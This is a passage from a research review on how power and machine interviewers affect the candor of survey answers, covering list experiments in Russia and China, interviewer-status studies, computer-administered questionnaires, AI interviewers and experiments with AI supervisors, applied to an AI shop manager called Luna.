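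They then collected 264 list experiments from three decades of research, all on topics where the original researchers had predicted a bias. In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones, so they can reveal a dangerous opinion without stating it. The difference between the result and the answers to a direct question estimates how much people hide.

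Across 21 studies, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14.2 percentage points. (This figure comes from *Errata*, a later note that corrects the article without changing its conclusions.) Across 13 studies, they understated their criticism of such regimes by about 8 points, and they also underreported selling their votes by about 8 points. Blair and colleagues were surprised that the average gap was close to zero for prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation, where researchers had worried about dishonesty for decades.

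A fourteen-point gap between stated and true support can mean that a large share of dissenters are lying. If 70% of people truly support a ruler and 84% say they do, then 14 of every 30 opponents, nearly half, are hiding their views.

The average bias of 14 points is a reasonable starting guess for a country about which one knows nothing else, but it is not a reliable correction for every dictator's approval rating because the bias varies widely between surveys. The estimates imply that half of all such surveys would have a bias between about 4.5 and 24 points, and that some would have no bias or even a negative one.

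The findings of no bias also need some caution, because list experiments are very imprecise. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Blair and colleagues say they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most areas, but they could easily miss smaller ones. The studies are still good evidence against assuming that people lie heavily about every sensitive topic.

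### When the method creates the gap

A more awkward objection is that list experiments may produce gaps when nobody is lying. In January 2015, 86% of Russians in a national survey said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments to put his support at about 80%, and found little sign that people were pretending. The same researchers ran list experiments again in 2020 and 2021, after his ratings had fallen and the state had become more openly repressive. This time, 63% to 69% of people expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at 40% to 54%. It looked as though many Russians had become afraid to answer honestly.

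But the researchers had also run list experiments about leaders whom Russians had no obvious reason to praise or avoid. In March 2021, Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, had 56% support when people were asked directly and 34% in a list experiment. In June, the figures for Leonid Brezhnev, a Soviet leader who died in 1982, were 61% and 39%. It seems unlikely that a fifth of Russians were pretending to like Brezhnev. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) attributes these gaps to artificial deflation: people tend to undercount the items on a list, and they undercount more when the list is longer. The list with Castro or Putin on it has one more name than the list it is compared with, so the experiment underestimates support for him.

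If undercounting affects all politicians equally, one can subtract Castro's gap from Putin's. In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin's gap was 21 points and Castro's was 14, which leaves 7 points that might be due to fear. With a different kind of list, Putin's gap was 29 points and Castro's was 31, which leaves nothing to attribute to fear. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't be sure. Undercounting may also differ between politicians, in which case the subtraction doesn't work.

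About 20% of people said directly that they supported Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government jailed in early 2021, and the list experiments gave roughly the same figure. If the lists undercounted his supporters as they did Castro's and Brezhnev's, more people supported him than would say so. Fear may therefore have led some people to hide their support for Navalny without adding much to the support people expressed for the government's leader.

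Undercounting may have skewed the averages in Blair and colleagues' review, which included the Russian experiments from 2015. If undercounting is common, the 14-point figure for exaggerated support is too high, because it includes some mistakes as well as lies, and the 8-point figure for hidden criticism is too low, because the lists missed some critics.

In China, the estimates are even further apart. A list experiment in a face-to-face survey in 2012 and 2013 found a gap of only about 4 points in distrust of the central government. In an online survey in June 2020, 94% of people said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but list experiments that year produced estimates between 65% and 70%. Undercounting could account for part of that drop. In the same research, nearly 40% of people indicated on a list that fear kept them from protesting, while 8% said so directly. Undercounting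 can't explain that difference, because it would have made the list figure smaller.

Carelessness might explain some of both results, because people who answer lists at random pull every estimate toward 50%. It would not explain a Russian list experiment that lowered estimated support for Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist presidential candidate, from 30% to 18%, since random answers would have raised it. The Chinese gap is probably partly real, but its size depends a lot on the method.

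### Who people think is asking

List experiments compare two ways of asking a question. Another approach asks everyone the same question and compares people who have different beliefs about who sent the interviewer. Afrobarometer, an independent research network that surveys public opinion across Africa, asks respondents who they think sent the interviewer, and many say the government.

*The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg 2017) analyzed answers from more than 140,000 people in 36 countries, and *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg 2022) extended the analysis to more than 228,000 people in 37. People who thought the government had commissioned the survey answered questions about their relationship to the state differently from people who thought the survey was independent, but only in the more autocratic countries.

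People weren't randomly assigned to believe that the government runs the survey, so those who believe it may be less educated, more isolated, or fonder of the government. Tannenberg checked for some of this by comparing the two groups' answers to harmless, apolitical questions, and found no difference in either autocracies or democracies. This makes it less likely that the groups differ in how they answer surveys generally. Their real political views could still differ, but that difference would have to exist in autocracies and not in democracies, which is a less natural explanation than fear.

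The effect doesn't appear everywhere. A comparison of Afrobarometer respondents in eight African countries found no systematic difference in answers about democracy, trust and corruption between those who thought the government was behind the survey and those who didn't. The two findings are compatible if most people in those eight countries had little to fear from criticizing their governments.

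Afrobarometer's interviewers were all independent, but in the autocracies it surveyed, people who believed they were not still answered less candidly. An employer that hires an outside firm to survey its staff may have the same problem if the staff think the firm will pass on their answers.

### Praise for a stranger's product

People also change their answers for someone who can't do anything to them. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, for *Yours is Better!*. In their first experiment, an interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and said one phone used her new video player. Of 200 men, 103 preferred that phone, 41 preferred the other one and 56 said the two looked the same. She had no power over their pay or work, and most would never see her again.

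The researchers also varied the difference in status between interviewer and respondent. Half of the men were students at an elite science institute, and half were auto rickshaw drivers who typically earned $5 to $10 a day. One interviewer was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighborhood. The other was a white foreigner who needed a translator to talk to the drivers. When the local woman interviewed students, 24 chose her phone and 14 chose the other phone. When the foreigner interviewed drivers, 35 chose hers and seven chose the other.

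In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer didn't say that either player was hers, 8% of drivers and 2% of students preferred the worse video. When the local interviewer said that the player showing it was hers, 36% of drivers preferred it. When the foreign interviewer said so, 54% of drivers and 20% of students did, so a developer who relied on her interviews with drivers would have shipped the worse product.

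Status may not have caused the difference between the two interviewers. In the first experiment, the difference in the drivers' answers could easily have been due to chance, and in the second it only just reached statistical significance. The translator may also have contributed, because the drivers who met the foreigner had two people waiting for their answer instead of one. The basic effect doesn't depend on any of this, since it also appeared among students, who were close to the interviewers in status and needed no translator.

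Many of the men explained their choice in detail. One student, who had just watched the same video twice, praised the better frame rate on the interviewer's phone. Dell and colleagues concluded that the men seemed to believe what they said. If so, they were candid, but their answers were still useless for judging the product. To fix this, the interviewer would have had to avoid saying which player was hers, and making the survey anonymous would not have helped. But people who lie to be polite can also give reasons, and at least one man seemed worried about the interviewer's reaction, asking her not to be cross if his opinion "wasn't the right one".

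### Which settings distort answers most

How much power someone has is a poor guide to how much it will distort people's answers. A foreigner with a phone moved the rickshaw drivers' answers by 46 points, while authoritarian governments seem to move expressed support by about 14 on average, and perhaps less. The methods are too different for an exact comparison, but the reporting model predicts that a small pressure can have a big effect when lying causes little discomfort. Few people feel bad about praising a stranger's video player, but many would find it harder to praise a ruler they hate, even with more to fear.

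Distortion tends to be large when people know that someone will read their answer and can act on it, as soldiers do with the routine health screening. It also tends to be large when the question concerns the power holder's own performance or product, because everyone can guess the welcome answer. Shame increases the distortion further. Distortion tends to be smaller for questions about ordinary troubles or matters the powerful don't care about, and in surveys whose respondents have reason to trust that only outsiders will see their answers. These patterns come from studies that differ in many other ways, and no experiment has varied all of these features together.

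There is also much less evidence about civilian employers than about armies and governments, though some exists, such as a survey on harassment in Bangladesh. Unlike most shop workers, soldiers can't easily quit, so the military figures may overstate the effect in ordinary workplaces, though less so for workers who badly need the job.

At Andon Market, an email from Luna asking staff what they think of its new schedule would have several features associated with large distortions. The replies would not be anonymous, Luna sets the shifts, and the staff could guess which answer would please a manager. An outside researcher who asked the same people about their commute could probably trust their answers.

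## Separating the effect of a machine asking the questions

Luna is both a machine and a boss. To find out how much of its effect on candor comes from being a machine, we can first look at machines that question people but have no power over them. Researchers have compared such machines with human interviewers and paper forms since at least 1969.

### Embarrassing questions on a screen

For *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Tourangeau and Smith (1996) sent interviewers with laptops to homes in Cook County, Illinois, to ask 339 adults about drugs and sex. They randomly assigned each household to one of three methods. In the first, the interviewer read the questions aloud and typed in the answers. In the second, respondents read the questions on the screen and typed the answers themselves, while the interviewer did paperwork nearby without looking. The third was the same as the second, except that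 respondents also heard a recording of the questions through earphones.

| Behavior | Told the interviewer | Typed it | Typed it, with recorded voice | Share who hid it from the interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used marijuana | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% | 32% |
| Ever used cocaine | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% | 45% |
| Oral sex in past five years | 51.5% | 64.6% | 75.3% | 32% |
| Anal sex in past five years | 4.8% | 9.8% | 20.2% | 76% |

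The last column assumes that the answers given with the recorded voice are true, much as the estimates for soldiers assumed that anonymous answers were true. The cocaine result could be due to chance, but the other three probably aren't.

More admissions don't necessarily mean more honesty, since people alone with a laptop might be careless or show off. The questions about sexual partners offer a partial check. In a closed population, men and women must have the same total number of opposite-sex partners, yet men in surveys regularly report more. Women who used the laptop with the recorded voice reported 66% more lifetime partners than women who spoke to an interviewer, while men reported about the same number either way. For the past year, men who used the laptop reported 25% fewer partners than men who were interviewed. Carelessness would not narrow the gap between men's and women's answers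 like this. However, the pattern was strong only among people who had first answered questions expressing strict views about sex, and those questions may have made them more worried about how they looked.

All three groups had a laptop in front of them, but only the first had to tell a person their answers, so the computer itself can't explain why that group admitted less. Tourangeau and Smith describe an experiment by Jobe and colleagues with 1,000 women in Chicago that separately varied whether the women had to tell a person their answers and whether a computer was used. Women reported more when they filled in the answers themselves, and it made little difference whether they used paper or a screen. An employer that wants franker answers to embarrassing questions may therefore get most of the benefit by giving people a paper form and an envelope.

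Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, reached a similar conclusion by combining 39 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare studies with different scales. People disclosed 0.62 standard deviations more to a computer than to a face-to-face interviewer. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 73% of the people who faced an interviewer. Compared with paper forms, the computer's advantage was only 0.20. The advantage was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16). The average over all 39 experiments was 0.33, but it fell to 0.21 when Weisband and Kiesler left out six with unusual results.

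Weisband and Kiesler expected computers to increase candor most among patients, prisoners and others whose lives depend heavily on other people's decisions. Medical and psychiatric patients did show a significantly larger effect than students or other adults. This is one of the few hints in the older research that a neutral machine is most useful to people under someone's power. But they note that patients may also have been poorer, known less about computers and had more experience of traditional tests.

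### Did the advantage wear off?

The computer's advantage was 0.63 standard deviations in studies published up to 1982, 0.28 in the next four years and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, and it fell again from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler thought people might have become less naive about computers, but the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than most other adults did. Alternatively, computer forms may have come to look more like ordinary tests, which reminded people that someone would evaluate their answers.

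A larger review found no steady decline after that. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) combined 48 samples with more than 125,000 people, surveyed between 1991 and 2010. Everyone filled in their own answers, on paper or on a computer. People admitted to sensitive behavior 19% more often on a computer, so if 10% admitted something on paper, about 12% would admit it on a screen. In the American samples, the estimated advantage fell from 25% in 1995 to 8% in 2000 and then rose to 19% in 2005. This curve explains only about an eighth of the variation between samples, so it would be unwise to extend it to the present.

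Whether respondents were alone mattered more than the year. Gnambs and Kaspar estimated an advantage of 61% with no other test takers around and 18% with others present. A recorded voice made no clear difference, which suggests that its large effect in Cook County was partly luck. They also cite an earlier review of seven studies in which reports of illicit drug use typically rose by about 30% when people recorded their own answers instead of telling an interviewer. Like the Chicago experiment, this suggests that removing the human listener has a larger effect than replacing paper with a computer.

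### Someone behind the screen

An AI interviewer that talks and reacts is more like a person than a form is, so it might bring back some of the embarrassment. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, tested this in 2014 with an animated interviewer that nodded, smiled and asked people about their sleep, their moods and what they were proud of. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was an AI program, and told the others that it was "like a puppet" and that a person in another room would see and hear them. They told both groups that their answers were anonymous. In each group, a program actually controlled the character in some interviews and a hidden person controlled it in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of what participants believed from the effect of who or what was in control.

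Only the belief affected how people felt about disclosing. On a questionnaire after the interview, people who thought they had talked to a program scored lower on fear of negative evaluation (16.5 against 18.6) and on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.3 against 59.8). Gratch and colleagues report a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4, close to the 0.37 they report for impression management. One participant complained about the people listening in, saying, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

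Of the 239 participants, at least 55 afterward named the wrong kind of operator, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Excluding them weakens the experiment, because people who doubted the story may have differed from those who accepted it, and random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were alike. If nearly a quarter of paid volunteers disbelieved or forgot a careful explanation of who was listening, one line of reassurance at the top of a staff survey will probably fail with many people too.

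Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how inclined people felt to disclose, rather than what they disclosed. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that a companion journal article by Lucas and colleagues (2014) found that people disclosed more honestly and openly when they believed they were talking only to a computer. The hidden listener was a stranger who could not affect their lives, so this is an effect of having an audience rather than of power.

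A human-looking interviewer may bring back some of the sense of having an audience. In an experiment that Weisband and Kiesler describe, people revealed less when a talking face on a screen asked the questions than when the same questions appeared as text. Gratch and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people who talked repeatedly with an animated character described themselves more flatteringly over time, while people who used a text system did so less. An employer that gives its survey bot a face and a warm voice may therefore build rapport but get somewhat less candid answers.

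### Rating a machine to its face

The rickshaw drivers in Bangalore praised a video player because the woman asking about it said it was hers. People might do the same for a machine that asks about itself. Clifford Nass and colleagues tested this in 1994 with Stanford students and a desktop computer. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a test and told every student that eight of their 12 answers were correct. It then displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well". Some students rated the session on that computer, and others rated it on an identical one in the next room.

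Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. With ten students in each group, the result implies a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The result became a foundation of the theory that Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), according to which people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings.

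In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, following the original script. The average was 5.7 on both computers. The data are consistent with a small courtesy effect, of up to about a third of a standard deviation, but not with one close to the size of the original. Heyselaar suggests that people are polite to machines only while the machines are new, as computers with any social behavior were in the early 1990s.

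But the 5.7 in both groups is close to the polite score from 1994, not the frank one. Heyselaar suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers share data through the cloud. If so, moving the questions to another device would no longer make people feel safe. Or the Dutch participants may simply have liked the session more than the Stanford students did. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

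Other studies give the politeness theory little support. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested it with robots, and FORRT's database of replications records the result as a failure in its entry *Are People Polite to Computers?* Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, held mock job interviews with 40 students. Every student heard the same recorded male voice, distorted so that it could pass for either a person or a program, and half of them believed it was a program. Those who believed it was a person smiled more and filled more silences, but both groups rated the interviewer about equally on a later questionnaire.

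The ratings depended more on whether the interviewer had accepted or rejected the students for the imaginary job than on whether it was a human or a computer. Accepted students found the interviewer more likable, more sociable and better at capturing their strengths. Ratings of an AI interviewer collected after people learn its decision will partly measure whether they liked the decision. The experimenter handed out the questionnaire, though, so the interviewer never asked for praise directly. With only 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference between the human and the computer.

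None of these experiments used a language model that thanks people, apologizes and remembers what they said. The computer in the Nass experiment never called itself "I". A chatbot gives people many more reasons to treat it socially, but it is no longer a novelty to people who use one every week.

### Less shame and more cheating

People seem to care less about being judged by a machine than by a person. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (*Observe, Ask, Intervene*, 2025) added an automated co-host to group video meetings and had it tell people when they were talking too much. Those people explained the criticism away, and the researchers concluded that AIs "exert little normative pressure". They also cite an experiment in which adults changed their answers to match those of other people but not those of humanoid robots.

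This indifference makes it easier both to admit something shameful and to lie for money. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) found that people cheated more when reporting to a machine than to a person. A drug user who tells an interviewer "never" is lying to protect their image, while someone who could gain from a false report may stay honest because a person might see through it. Reporting to a machine weakens both motives, so the result is consistent with the survey research.

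The reporting model from earlier can show the two effects together. Suppose a parent skipped ten meals last month so that the children could eat, and a charity volunteer asks how many. Each meal the parent admits to adds 4 units of embarrassment, so *k* is −4. The discomfort of lying, *c*, is 1, half of it from conscience and half from the fear of looking like a liar. The answer shifts by *k*/(2*c*), or −2, so the parent reports eight. If a machine asks and the parent doesn't care what it thinks, *k* is 0 and the parent reports all ten.

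Now suppose the charity gives more food to people who have skipped more meals, and each extra meal reported is worth 2. With the volunteer, the reward offsets half of the embarrassment, so *k* is −2 and the parent reports nine. With the machine, *k* is 2. Only conscience still restrains the parent, so *c* is 0.5 and the parent reports 12. The volunteer's number is closer to the truth, though a researcher might take the machine's higher number for greater disclosure.

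The surveys of drug use did not have this problem because nobody gained anything by claiming to have used cocaine. When an admission brings money, sympathy or lighter duties, a rise in admissions after switching to a machine could come from honesty, exaggeration or both. The collector then needs to compare the answers with a record, such as a receipt or a medical file.

### AI interviewers

Language models can now automate interviews with open questions and follow-ups. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, October 2026), a randomized study by researchers in Copenhagen, compared an AI interviewer with human ones. In text chats, 41 students discussed a time they got help with their studies and a time they needed help but did not ask for it. They knew whether a person or an AI was asking. The AI was a small model running on the researchers' own equipment, so no outside company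 received the answers.

The AI asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers in about the same time, and students produced about 65% more text per interview with it. Individual answers tended to be longer with human interviewers, though this could be due to chance. Two coders found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

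Longer transcripts are not necessarily more candid. A student can write three paragraphs about a statistics course and leave out that they were too ashamed to ask the professor for help. Guven and colleagues could not check what students left out, and they note that knowing who was asking may have led students to disclose more or less.

Students skipped 22 questions from the AI and none from the human interviewers. They may have felt freer to refuse a machine, which would fit with their caring less about how they looked to it. They may also have grown tired of its many questions. If they did feel freer to refuse, the skips are useful, because a collector can see them, while a polite evasion given to a human looks like any other answer.

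Telephone trials have mostly measured whether people will tolerate an AI interviewer. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested a talking AI built by VKL Research, where several of them work, on members of a US survey panel. The AI tried to reach 104 people in April 2025, and 70 picked up. Of those, 29 hung up during the introduction, which disclosed that the caller was an AI, and 30 finished the survey. A human interviewer later called only people who had answered at least one of the AI's questions, and a majority said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person. These follow-up calls excluded the people who had hung up during the introduction.

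Comfort is also a poor guide to candor, as the soldiers' answers about their health forms suggested. To measure disclosure, researchers would have to put the same sensitive questions to people interviewed by an AI and people interviewed by a human, as Tourangeau and Smith did, and preferably check the answers against records.

The same trial happens to include a comparison like the Nass experiment, but with a modern AI. Some people received a 123-question survey and others a 46-question version. When the AI itself asked how the interview had gone, the two groups gave similar ratings. When the human interviewer asked a few days later, the short-survey group was far more positive than the long-survey group. Perhaps people were too polite to tell the AI that it had gone on too long. But the second call reached only 24 people, and some of them had quit the survey before the AI asked for a rating,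 so the difference between the AI's results and the interviewer's may come from who answered.

The AI's style may also matter. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review whose lead authors also work at VKL Research, describes a study of text chatbots in which a more conversational style led people to disclose more about themselves but give slightly more socially desirable answers. A friendly chatbot could therefore collect a longer, more personal account that is also a little more flattering to the person giving it.

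### A machine that acts on the answers

People are franker with these machines because they don't expect to be judged or to face consequences. They can be wrong about this even when the machine has no power of its own. Weisband and Kiesler warned that people may have an "illusion of privacy" and feel that their answers disappear into the computer. They mention six assistants at William Morris, the Hollywood talent agency, who lost their jobs after candid emails about their bosses went to an administrator by mistake.

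With an AI manager, consequences no longer depend on an accident. Suppose a new shop assistant didn't understand the refund procedure and needs to hear it again. She might rather ask a training program than a colleague, because the program won't think she is slow. If Luna explains it instead, the assistant may still be spared the embarrassment, but Luna could mention the request when Andon Labs asks which workers to keep. If that worry kept her from asking, it wouldn't help that a machine doesn't look down on her.

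A machine with power might get less candid answers to questions about the boss than a human with the same power would. The assistant's true satisfaction is 4, and she expects each extra point on her rating to bring her 2 in better shifts. If a human manager asks and the assistant's discomfort at lying is 1, she reports 5. If Luna asks and she feels half as bad about lying to a machine, she reports 6. This prediction assumes that she expects Luna to reward praise as a human would. If she doesn't, *k* will be smaller and her answer could be closer to the truth.

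The advantage of having a machine ask the questions should last longest on subjects that are embarrassing but irrelevant to the machine's decisions. Workers must believe that these subjects are irrelevant and that no person with power over them will read the answers. Luna's staff know that Andon Labs, which employs them, can go through Luna's records. The participants who heard about a listener in the next room were in much the same position, except that the listener was not their employer.

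## Weighing experiments in which an AI supervises or assesses people

An ideal experiment would give half the staff of a shop an AI boss and the other half a human boss with the same powers. Researchers would know what every employee really thought, so they could compare how candid each group was with its boss. Existing experiments mostly fall short of this in one of two ways. In some, participants only imagine that the AI has power. In others, the AI sets real pay, but the researchers measure effort or feelings, not whether people say what they believe.

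### Speaking up to an imaginary boss

In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked people in China to imagine working for either a human manager or an AI system called Leaoid. The AI scenario is close to the situation at Andon Market, but participants did not actually work for the AI. The paper is a preprint and does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

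In one story, set in a factory, the boss had a great deal of power over the employee's tasks, appraisals and pay. The boss asked staff if they were dissatisfied with the boss or the company. The employee thought the boss's work process was unclear and slowed everyone down, but was torn between saying so and keeping quiet. Participants rated how willing they would be to speak up, from 1 to 9. The last column of the table gives each gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

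| Experiment | Problem to raise | AI boss | Human boss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (186 people) | Flaws in how the boss ran three workplaces | 7.13 | 6.70 | 0.33 |
| Second (99 people) | Uneven workloads | 7.15 | 6.26 | 0.57 |
| Second (99 other people) | Conflict between colleagues | 6.96 | 6.63 | 0.24 |
| Third (453 people) | A weak investment plan | 7.26 | 6.96 | 0.30 |

The factory story described Leaoid, the AI boss, as having strong reasoning and communication skills, but for the human boss it mentioned only three years of experience. The third experiment gave both bosses the same skills, and the AI's advantage was still about the same size, so the flattering description can't explain all of it.

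Wang and colleagues call uneven workloads a cognitive problem and conflict between colleagues an emotional one, and conclude that people prefer to speak up to an AI only about cognitive problems. The evidence for that limit is weak. With about 50 people in each group, the true gap for the emotional problem could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9 points. That gap differs clearly from the gap for the cognitive problem only after statistical adjustments, including one for how well participants thought the boss could handle suggestions. This adjustment is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation that people doubt an AI can handle emotional problems, because if it had worked, it would have removed the effect of that doubt.

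They also propose that people tell an AI boss more because they think an algorithm is fairer and therefore feel safer with it. Participants in the third experiment did rate the AI boss as fairer (7.53 against 7.05) and safer to talk to (7.11 against 6.59). In the statistical model, these two ratings accounted for nearly all of the AI's advantage, but about two thirds of the effect went through safety without involving fairness.

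However, participants said how willing they were to speak up before they rated fairness and safety. Someone who had just said they would talk to Leaoid might have rated it as safe in order to be consistent. The safety questions also included whether they could express their true thoughts to the boss, which is nearly the same as whether they would speak up.

None of these participants had anything to lose, because they received the equivalent of about a dollar and Leaoid did not control the payment. The experiments also measured intended voice, and people may overestimate how willing they are to speak up. Even toward human bosses, intended voice scored between 6 and 7 out of 9, which seems high for criticizing the person who sets one's pay.

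People can easily restate this kind of result as a fact about real workplaces. The Royal Australian Air Force says on a learning page that personnel are often more willing to be honest with AI leaders than with human managers, because AI seems fairer and less socially risky. This claim closely matches the findings of Wang and colleagues, but nobody in their experiments had an AI leader, and the experiments did not measure honesty.

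### Less fear of judgment, but less trust

*Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments on whether people follow an imaginary supervisor's advice to do good. In one, 250 people imagined receiving a bonus of 10,000 yuan while a colleague was in trouble. They said how much they would donate, learned that their supervisor recommended 5,600 yuan, and then chose again. Xu and colleagues measured how far each person moved toward the recommendation, so someone who went from 1,600 yuan to 3,600 had moved halfway.

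People moved less for an AI supervisor than for a human one, and they were 0.28 standard deviations less afraid of its judgment. The fear scale included the statement that the supervisor would "look down on me" after a poor performance. A low score on this scale doesn't mean that people feel safe, because a worker may be sure that Luna won't look down on anybody and still worry about next week's shifts.

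Another of the experiments is more useful here because it varied the type of supervisor and its power separately, though the 272 participants only imagined being supervised. Half read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they said and did, including the donation. The other half read that it would evaluate only their performance at work, not the donation. When the donation counted, people moved 72% of the way toward a human supervisor's recommendation and 50% of the way toward an AI's. When it didn't count, they moved 26% of the way on average, with no clear difference between human and AI.

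So people deferred more to an AI that judged the donation than to a human who didn't. Being judged also changed the fear score about four times as much as switching from a human to an AI supervisor had in the earlier experiment. If answers to a staff survey follow the same pattern, having an AI run the survey will improve candor less than keeping the answers out of people's evaluations. But donating is different from answering a survey, and some participants may have sincerely changed their minds about how much they ought to give.

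The machine may also have had less influence because it seemed like a machine. In a further experiment, people moved 42% of the way toward the advice of an AI called CyBer, which the researchers described in the third person. They moved 62% of the way toward the advice of an AI that introduced itself with "Hi! I'm Archie", close to the human's 72%. Luna has a human name and interviewed its staff by phone, so it is probably more like Archie than CyBer.

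People seem to resist both good and bad advice from an AI. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lanz and colleagues, which found that employees are less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This makes it less likely that people simply object to moral lectures from machines. An AI supervisor may just exert less social pressure, whatever it asks for.

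People can trust a boss less even when they fear it less. Li and Bitterly (2024), in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management*, surveyed 400 delivery riders in mainland China and ran three experiments. According to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they work, riders managed by AI rated their management as less kind, warm and caring, and trusted it less, than riders managed by a mix of AI and humans. The riders' managers had real power over them, but the riders weren't assigned to managers at random. The experiments used hypothetical situations. In one, people saw an AI manager as a bigger problem when asking for bereavement leave than when asking for a vacation.

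Trust also depends on the kind of workplace. An earlier poster, *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022), reported that people trusted a human manager more than an algorithm in a supportive workplace but distrusted both equally in an abusive one. HKUST's *AI managers may be efficient do workers trust them* (2025) explains that an AI can earn as much trust as a human for routine tasks, such as coordinating deliveries, by being reliable and competent.

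These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if an AI boss makes speaking up less frightening but also less likely to help. In the earlier model, an employee speaks up only if her expected gain exceeds the burden of speaking. Suppose an improvement is worth 50 to her, she gives a human boss a 10% chance of making it, and the burden is 6. Her expected gain is 5, so she stays quiet. An AI boss lowers the burden to 4, so she tells it that the workload is uneven. But if the problem is a feud between two colleagues, she may give the AI only a 6% chance of solving it. Her expected gain is then 3, so she stays quiet, even though she fears the AI less than the human boss.

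### An AI that sets real pay

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave an AI control over real money. They built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools, and recruited 382 players as workers. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After every round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents. The workers then rated how fair the evaluation was. In every round, they also answered questions about their motivation.

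Some workers had a human manager, who was another participant. Others had an AI manager that judged them by how quickly they progressed toward the pickaxe. The human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round and the AI paid 18 cents, about 40% less. Workers under the AI probably received less than a human would have paid them, although no worker's pay fell from an earlier level. Even so, the two groups rated their treatment as about equally fair and were about equally motivated.

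The workers had real money at stake, but only a small amount. Every worker also received $7.80 for taking part, so the harsher AI manager reduced a typical worker's total earnings by 33 cents, or about 4%. People might react quite differently to an employer who paid them 40% less for a month.

Employers often rely on complaints to alert them to problems, but that would not have worked here. The two groups' fairness ratings gave no sign that one group was earning much less. Workers couldn't complain either, because Dong and colleagues had switched off messages between workers and managers, and workers couldn't talk to one another. An employer that moves its staff to an AI manager and hears no protest should check the payroll before concluding that nobody has lost anything.

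Dong and colleagues think that workers reacted less emotionally to the AI because it seemed impartial. Under a human manager, workers who received a lower rating than they had given themselves felt much less fairly treated than other workers. Under the AI, this difference was less than half as large. The larger difference returned when a human manager delivered ratings after seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers inferred that workers reacted less emotionally from the fairness ratings and did not measure anger or resentment directly.

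Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. Many of the workers rated by the AI got what they thought they deserved, and because they saw only their own pay, they couldn't know that a human would probably have paid them more. The AI rated 88% of performances as intermediate, the level that most workers had given themselves. The human managers were more generous and rated 46% of performances as advanced, while only 31% of self-ratings were that high.

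Muted emotion is different from lost candor. Two workers might both give a rating of "fair," one because she feels fairly treated, even if she earned little, and the other because she feels cheated but wants to protect her pay in the next round. Only the second is hiding what she feels. Private ratings might bring out her complaint, but they wouldn't help the first worker, who would need to learn what other people earn. The Minecraft data can't show how many workers there were of each kind, because the study didn't separately measure what workers felt.

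A second, even harsher AI manager paid 11 cents a round, and both fairness ratings and motivation fell under it. An AI's apparent gender may also affect how people react to it. Trinity College Dublin (2026) describes an experiment by Hao Cui and Taha Yasseri in which a manager could give a small bonus to one member of a team of three. Participants reacted more negatively to missing out on the bonus when the manager was an AI presented as female. Andon Labs calls Luna "her", so even a candid rating of Luna might partly reflect prejudice against female bosses.

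### Working and answering to suit the judge

More money depended on the AI judge in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), which paid 208 online workers $8 to write captions for 20 pictures, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. The workers knew whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade their captions. Those with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94), but their captions were worse than those of the same length written for the human judge. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly from pasted text.

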